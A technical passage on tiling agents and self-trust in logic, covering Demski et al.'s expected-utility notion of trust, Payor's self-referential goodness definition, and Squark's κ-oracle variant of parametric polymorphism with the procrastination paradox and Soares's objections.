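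### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

The more recent *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from expected utility. It cites the 2013 paper for the obstacle from Löb's theorem, and also cites Stuart Armstrong's remark that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It says that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. An agent with a certain design tiles if its earlier stages trust its later ones in this sense. The paper's theorems do not use κ.

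The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses a policy at the start that specifies an action for every situation. It then has nothing to gain from modifying itself, as long as only its outward behaviour affects the result, because it could have included in the policy anything a self-modification would make it do later.

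Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything and no stage of the agent has to trust another. They want to meet the 2013 paper's requirement that a parent need not be able to predict its successor's choices. The parent's proof in T_κ does so, since it refers to the successor's action only as "some action c".

They therefore turn to a version of the theory in which the agent chooses one action at a time, but such an agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets the first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red both times and get $5. An agent with this problem would have reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to assume that the problem doesn't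 occur.

The main result for this version concerns an action that fixes one later choice in advance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fixing the later choice is worth exactly as much as making that choice anyway when the time comes.
2. The best possible later choice is worth at least as much.
3. The agent knows that it will choose whatever its own rule ranks highest.
4. So it expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice alone.

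Line 3 is the step that involves trust, like line 2 of the parent's proof for T_κ. The agent knows its rule but not what the rule will select. To get from line 3 to line 4, Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent already values "whatever I shall choose" as highly as the best choice. They call this rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

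The theorem is also narrower than the result for T_κ. It covers only self-modifications that change a single later choice and do not force another self-modification. With T_κ, the successor can take any action, including building another agent. However, an agent using T_κ acts only on proofs and cannot weigh a small risk against a large gain. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and hope to drop some of the assumptions by using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

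### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's agents still act on proofs. His May 2025 result does not use κ either, but its definition shows what κ adds.

Payor uses the game with the chocolate, in which a program and all its successors have to accept some. His agent first accepts a successor if it can prove that every chain of accepted successors, starting from that one, takes the chocolate. The agent then cannot prove itself good, for the familiar reason. So he changes what "good" means:

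> X is good if X takes the chocolate and, whenever X accepts a successor Y, there is a proof that Y is good.

The definition refers to itself, but only inside "there is a proof that", so Gödel's methods make it legitimate. The new agent takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when it finds a proof that Y is good. Showing that this agent is good requires showing that whenever there is a proof that Y is good, there is a proof that Y is good. This is trivial, so the agent accepts a copy of itself.

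Löb's theorem usually makes trust harder, but here it helps, because it implies that all solutions to a definition of this kind are provably equivalent. One reader had objected that there might be many solutions and that agents using different ones would not trust each other, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

Payor's agent proves less about the future than the agent with T_κ. It knows that its successor will have a proof for whatever it accepts, but it cannot conclude from this that the next successor will take the chocolate. As with Giles's definition, only someone outside can remove the layers of proof and see that the whole chain is safe. The parent with T_κ, however, proves within its own theory that OK(s) holds up to t + κ.

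The agent also rejects some harmless successors. Payor gives the example of a program that accepts Y when it finds a proof that there is a proof that Y is good. To approve this program, his agent would have to show that if the theory proves that such a proof exists, then one does exist. This is another instance of the soundness schema, and the theory lacks it.

By this report's own calculation, T_κ can handle the corresponding case. Suppose a successor takes action c at time u when T_κ proves "T_κ proves that c is safe up to u + κ". If κ > 0, the schema gives "T_κ proves that c is safe up to u + κ", because the replacement does not affect claims about what T_κ proves. Applying the schema again gives "c is safe up to u + κ − 1". The two layers of proof lower κ by only 1 in total, and the tick between building and acting offsets this decrease. The same holds for any fixed number of layers.

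Payor regards his solution as brittle because it works only where one can insert an extra "there is a proof that" just before the successor searches for proofs. He would like a theory that derives this adjustment from general principles, by tracking the length of proofs or how far an agent's trust in itself extends, and he says such a theory should draw on Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism.

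## An oracle that always answers that κ is larger

Squark, a LessWrong author, found another way to let successors use the assumptions κ > 0, κ > 1 and so on. In 2014 Squark was working on a measure of how intelligent an arbitrary program is. The measure counted proofs in a formal system, so a self-modifying program could score badly just because the system could not prove its successors trustworthy. T_κ helps with that problem, but Squark also needed bounds on expected utility. With a time limit of κ steps, where κ may be 0, T_κ can prove almost nothing useful about expected utility.

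Squark's variant keeps the axioms of T_κ and drops the time limit. Each agent can instead consult a κ-oracle, a device that takes a number n and answers whether κ is greater than n. The agents assume that the answers are correct, but the device always answers yes.

### The licensing criterion

The setting is an endless sequence of programs, A_0, A_1, A_2 and so on. Each runs once and outputs a move in the world and the program that runs next. The programs have no sensors. A program that finds no suitable proof makes a fixed, harmless move called the fallback.

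T_κ can describe how these programs behave when they consult a correct κ-oracle. The sentence "A_0 outputs b" therefore contains κ, because a different κ could mean different answers and so a different output. The goal G usually contains κ for the same reason, since it concerns what the programs do. The criterion is:

> A_0 may output b if, for some n to which the oracle has answered yes, T_κ proves that if κ > n and A_0 outputs b, then G.

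A_0 never proves κ > n. Its program simply allows it to act once it has both the proof and the oracle's answer.

Nate Soares, Fallenstein's co-author on self-reference in self-improving agents, discussed the variant with Squark in the comments. He first suspected that an agent could satisfy the criterion with any action by choosing an n so large that κ > n is false. That would work if T_κ could prove κ ≤ n for some particular n, but it can't, because its axioms are true for every ordinary value of κ. T_κ does prove that some n is at least as large as κ, so it matters that the agent must choose a particular n before the proof begins.

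### Why a parent may build such a successor

Suppose A_0 considers an output b that includes a successor, B. Squark's proposition needs two assumptions, both of which T_κ must be able to prove. One is that if A_0 outputs b and B then falls back, G holds. The other describes B's program:

> B outputs an action c other than the fallback only if, for some n, the oracle has answered yes and T_κ proves that if κ + 1 > n and B outputs c, then G, with κ + 1 in place of κ throughout.

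"Throughout" includes the oracle. The theorem B needs is about programs that consult an oracle for κ + 1, so B is built to treat the device as an oracle for κ + 1, while A_0 treats the same device as an oracle for κ.

A_0 can now reason in T_κ as follows, assuming that κ > 0 and that it outputs b:

1. If B falls back, G holds by the first assumption.
2. If B outputs some other c, then for some n the oracle has answered yes, and T_κ proves: if κ + 1 > n and B outputs c when it consults an oracle for κ + 1, then G holds for programs with that oracle.
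3. Since κ > 0, the trust schema applies and puts κ − 1 in place of κ. Every κ + 1 becomes κ: if κ > n and B outputs c when it consults an oracle for κ, then G.
4. The oracle answered yes to n, so κ > n. B did output c. So G.

T_κ therefore proves that if κ > 0 and A_0 outputs b, then G holds. This is what the criterion requires for n = 0. When A_0 asks the oracle whether κ > 0, the oracle answers yes, so A_0 may build B.

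With κ = 5, the schema lets A_0 rely on B's theorem only with 4 in place of κ. A theorem about an oracle for κ would then describe a device that starts answering no at 4, but A_0 believes that its own device starts answering no at 5. B's theorem is about an oracle for κ + 1, so it still describes the right device when 4 replaces κ. B's criterion thus compensates for the lowering of κ by using κ + 1, whereas the time-indexed criterion relied on the tick between building a successor and its first action.

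By the same argument, B can build a successor that works with κ + 2, and so on. Each generation needs a slightly stronger premise. B must assume κ > 0 under its own interpretation of κ. Because it takes the device to be an oracle for κ + 1, it has to ask whether κ + 1 is larger than 1. The next agent asks about 2, and A_m asks about m.

### What the oracle adds to a list of axioms

A parent with the large-κ theory was stuck because it did not know which axiom κ > m its successor's proof would use. The parent here doesn't know n either. But it knows that the successor asked the oracle about n before acting and believes that the oracle is correct, so the successor's action is evidence that κ > n. Line 4 uses this without anyone having to work out n.

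Every agent in the line can use the oracle to prove theorems that T_κ alone cannot. An agent that wants Goodstein's theorem asks whether κ > 0, and one that wants the theorems of T+1000 asks whether κ > 999. Its successors can ask the same questions, so the line doesn't get weaker.

This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the parent's trust still has a limit. A_0 can prove that B's theorems are reliable when they rest on premises below κ, and it expects the oracle to refuse any others.

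An agent that believes this oracle is correct is mistaken. T_κ proves that κ is a number, so a correct oracle must answer no when asked whether κ is larger than κ itself, but the real device never answers no. Each yes adds one of the assumptions κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on. Together they make up the large-κ theory, which is consistent but true only of a nonstandard κ. In a model of that theory, the first no comes at κ, which is beyond every number the agent could actually ask about, so the agent can never discover its mistake from the oracle's answers.

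Because of this mistake, A_0 also believes that the oracle will answer no to agent number κ in its line of successors, and that this agent will then fall back. Squark saw the same limitation in a formal system by the mathematician Nik Weaver. Weaver had replied to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in a paper and, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), gave a tutorial on it at the institute's December workshop.

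### Whether anyone presses the button

Squark's proposition assumes nothing about G, so we can try it on a goal with no deadline, such as "some agent presses the button at some time". Soares asked for exactly this, with pressing the button as the fallback.

A_0 considers waiting and building B. If B falls back, it presses the button, and G holds. If B does anything else, it has a proof that G will hold. The proposition therefore allows A_0 to wait, and it allows B and every agent after it to wait for the same reason. Nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has a proof that someone will.

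This is the procrastination paradox. Yudkowsky calls the theorem that applied to Herreshoff's chain the "Procrastination Theorem".

T_κ with the original time limit avoids this problem, though crudely. Suppose an agent at time t has to prove that someone presses the button by time t + κ. The proof must cover κ = 0, so it must show that someone presses the button by time t, which means the agent has to press it immediately.

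One could remove κ from the goal and require T_κ to prove that someone presses the button at some time. From the successor's proof, the schema would then let the parent conclude only that if κ > 0, someone presses the button. This leaves out the case κ = 0, so the parent may not wait on those grounds. The parent may leave the job to a successor only if it can establish for itself that the button will get pressed, for instance by running the successor's program in advance.

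According to Soares, the original method requires designers to split the safety condition into conditions on individual time steps. This works for a goal such as keeping a valve shut, but it gives designers no good way to express "press the button some day, but there's no hurry".

### Why the proofs are true and the button stays up

The agents with the oracle are not using a false schema. The following comparison, worked out here, shows what goes wrong. Suppose each agent relies only on the argument above, so that A_m continues if the oracle says κ > m and otherwise falls back. Alongside the button, take an example that Squark gave in reply to Soares. Agent A_m should output m² + 1, so the line should produce 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. The fallback is 0, and the goal allows for it:

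> Either every A_m outputs m² + 1, or the first output that breaks the pattern is 0.

| Oracle | Outputs in the number example | Actions in the button example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for κ = 0 | 0 | press |
| Correct for κ = 1 | 1, 0 | wait, press |
| Correct for κ = 3 | 1, 2, 5, 0 | wait, wait, wait, press |
| Always answers yes | 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, ... | wait, wait, wait, wait, ... |

Both goals are achieved in the first three rows, as they would be for any other ordinary value of κ, and T_κ's theorems are true in all of these cases. The last row is the actual case, and it doesn't correspond to any ordinary κ. The button example fails there, but the number example still succeeds, and does better than A_0 expected because no agent ever has to output 0.

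The failure is consistent with the fact that all κ-free theorems of the large-κ theory are true, because "some agent presses the button" is not κ-free here. The agents' behaviour depends on the oracle, which T_κ describes in terms of κ. In a nonstandard model, an agent does press the button at step κ, which comes after all the standard steps.

### Goals whose failure shows

Squark's remedy is to restrict the goals. If a history fails an allowed goal, it must have a finite initial segment such that every history beginning with that segment also fails.

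The number example meets this condition. If the outputs begin 1, 2, 7, the goal has failed, and nothing later agents do can change that. The button example does not, because somebody might still press the button however long the agents have waited.

Squark claimed that an agent is guaranteed to achieve any goal of the permitted kind, without spelling out a proof. One can fill it in as follows, if the base theory is true and every agent stops searching after a finite time:

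1. Suppose the real history fails G. Then some finite initial stretch already shows the failure.
2. The agents in that stretch asked the oracle finitely many questions. Choose an ordinary number k larger than any number that they or A_0 asked about.
3. A correct oracle for κ = k would have given the same answers, so the agents would have produced the same initial stretch, and G would have failed there as well.
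4. But A_0 acted on a theorem of T_κ, which is true when κ = k. So G holds for κ = k, which contradicts line 3.

A deadline is enough to ensure that the button gets pressed. Suppose the goal is that some agent presses it by step 100. A_99 may wait, because A_100 can still press it in time. But the same argument doesn't allow A_100 to wait, because its successor's fallback would come at step 101 and the first assumption of the proposition would fail, so A_100 presses the button.

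In the number example, B must prove that its own output will help to achieve the whole goal, so it needs to know that A_0's output was 1. It can find out by running A_0's program, again treating the oracle as one for κ + 1. If A_0 never built B, B might not find a suitable proof, in which case it would output 0.

Fallenstein's series of true theories, in which each proves the next consistent, suits much the same kind of goal, as long as a calculation can check each initial stretch. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) examines which endless sequences of n-consistent theories can each prove the next n-consistent, where n-consistency is a graded strengthening of consistency. The answer depends on n, on how complex the sequence's definition may be, and even on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

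For agents that care about degrees of success, Squark's condition requires the utility function to be upper semicontinuous. This means that if histories resemble the real one for longer and longer stretches, and each is worth at least v, then the real one is worth at least v too. As κ grows, the rows of the table resemble the last row in this way. Histories in which somebody presses the button at step 3, step 300 and step 3,000,000 are all full successes, but they approach a history in which nobody ever presses it, which is a complete failure.

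### How much the paradox matters

The same problem arises in a later version of the paradox that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Each agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If every agent is certain of this, none of them has to press it, and their beliefs are consistent with one another even if nobody ever does.

Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to be continuous there, so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference. One commenter thought this might be the right requirement anyway, but asked whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Continuity implies that it could. Squark's weaker condition does not imply this, since it allows the goal "civilization never ends", whose failure can be observed as soon as civilization ends.

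Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because real agents may never face infinitely many chances to put something off, and many sound methods break down in infinite problems. Someone replied that people immediately see that the button won't get pressed unless they press it, so a theory without this conclusion doesn't capture how people reason about infinite cases. I find this reply only partly convincing, because requiring a finite-failure condition or a deadline asks little of a designer. The danger is that a designer may not notice the need for one, since every proof in the line is correct.

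### Soares's objections

Soares raised the procrastination paradox, which Squark conceded at once, and asked how the oracle would be expressed in logic. An axiom that κ is greater than every n would make the theory inconsistent, since κ would be greater than itself. If instead the parent could prove that κ is greater than each particular n, but not the general statement, Soares thought that Squark had reinvented Herreshoff's guarded descending chain.

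Squark answered that the agent gets the cases from a device instead of proving them, and that its program permits it to act on them. Despite this difference, the pattern is close to Herreshoff's, because each agent gets every particular case it asks for but never the general claim. Squark later agreed that the variant was in some ways closer to Herreshoff's chain than to Fallenstein's method. Like the chain, it keeps its mathematical strength and is open to procrastination. Its advantage is that nobody has to choose an arbitrary unprovable sentence, such as the consistency of ZFC, to guard the trust.

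Soares also asked a practical question that arises for a device but not for a sentence, which is how a parent knows that its successor's oracle is accurate. Squark saw no difficulty as long as the agent rewrites the program on the same hardware and leaves the same device attached. Checking a newly built device is harder. Squark thought it possible up to some finite level of confidence, but did not claim to have a satisfactory solution.

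Soares also objected that the variant reduces to ordinary parametric polymorphism. The parent's proof needs only the premise κ > 0, so the larger premises seem unnecessary. The successor then has to prove G with κ + 1 in place of κ, and the parent still doesn't trust the successor numbered κ. Squark replied that G means "the world is safe for κ steps" in the original method, but can be anything in the variant, for instance that the output at step m equals m².

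Each of them seems to be right about a different class of goals. If G is "all is well up to time κ", raising κ by one gives "all is well up to time κ + 1". The time-indexed criterion requires exactly that of a successor that acts one tick later, so the variant reduces to the original for this goal. If a goal has no such time limit, the case κ = 0 is no longer trivial. Each generation then needs a larger premise than the last, as A_m's question about m shows, and the oracle has to supply it.

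The discussion never settled the point. While answering Soares's request for a worked example, Squark found that the proposition's second assumption was incomplete and corrected it. Soares said that he and Fallenstein were too busy to study the system properly.

### Letting κ be an ordinal

Squark disliked the agents' belief that the line effectively ends at agent κ, and tried to remove it in a second post, dated 9 May 2014 in LessWrong's index of posts on *tiling agents*. Squark proposed letting κ stand for an ordinal, so that an agent could learn from the oracle that κ is at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, and conclude that the line never ends. An abstract quantity that agents only ask an oracle about could perhaps be infinite in this way, though a time limit hardly could.

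The new schema said that if the theory proves φ, then φ holds with any smaller ordinal in place of κ. Squark argued that its axioms were true by the same induction as for T_κ, carried on through the infinite ordinals. (Technically, κ stood for the index of an ordinal in some computable system of notation, and the designer fixed in advance how far the system went.)

Squark reckoned that A_0 would have to check that κ is at least ω to know that the line is infinite, and at least ω + 1 to know that A_1 would know it too. All the agents would know it only if κ were at least ω + ω. Soares objected that every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line would still be finite from the parent's point of view. Squark answered that the line contains no descending sequence, because each successor's criterion adds one to κ to compensate.

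The proof failed at that compensation, as Squark later realised. B's theorem is about κ + 1, and the parent needs to turn it into a theorem about κ. This requires an ordinal α with α + 1 = κ, which does not exist when κ is a limit ordinal such as ω. Every ordinal below ω is finite, and adding 1 to a finite ordinal gives another finite one. The schema therefore lets the parent draw conclusions about oracles for 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not about an oracle for ω.

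Choosing a larger ordinal does not repair the argument. From ω + 5, the parent can subtract 1 five times before reaching ω, so the argument covers only five steps of trust. Any infinite ordinal is a limit ordinal plus some finite number, and that finite number is how many steps the argument covers. Squark withdrew the ordinal version with a note at the top of the post, but left the post up for the discussion below it. The error does not affect the version in which κ is a natural number, because every natural number above 0 has a predecessor.
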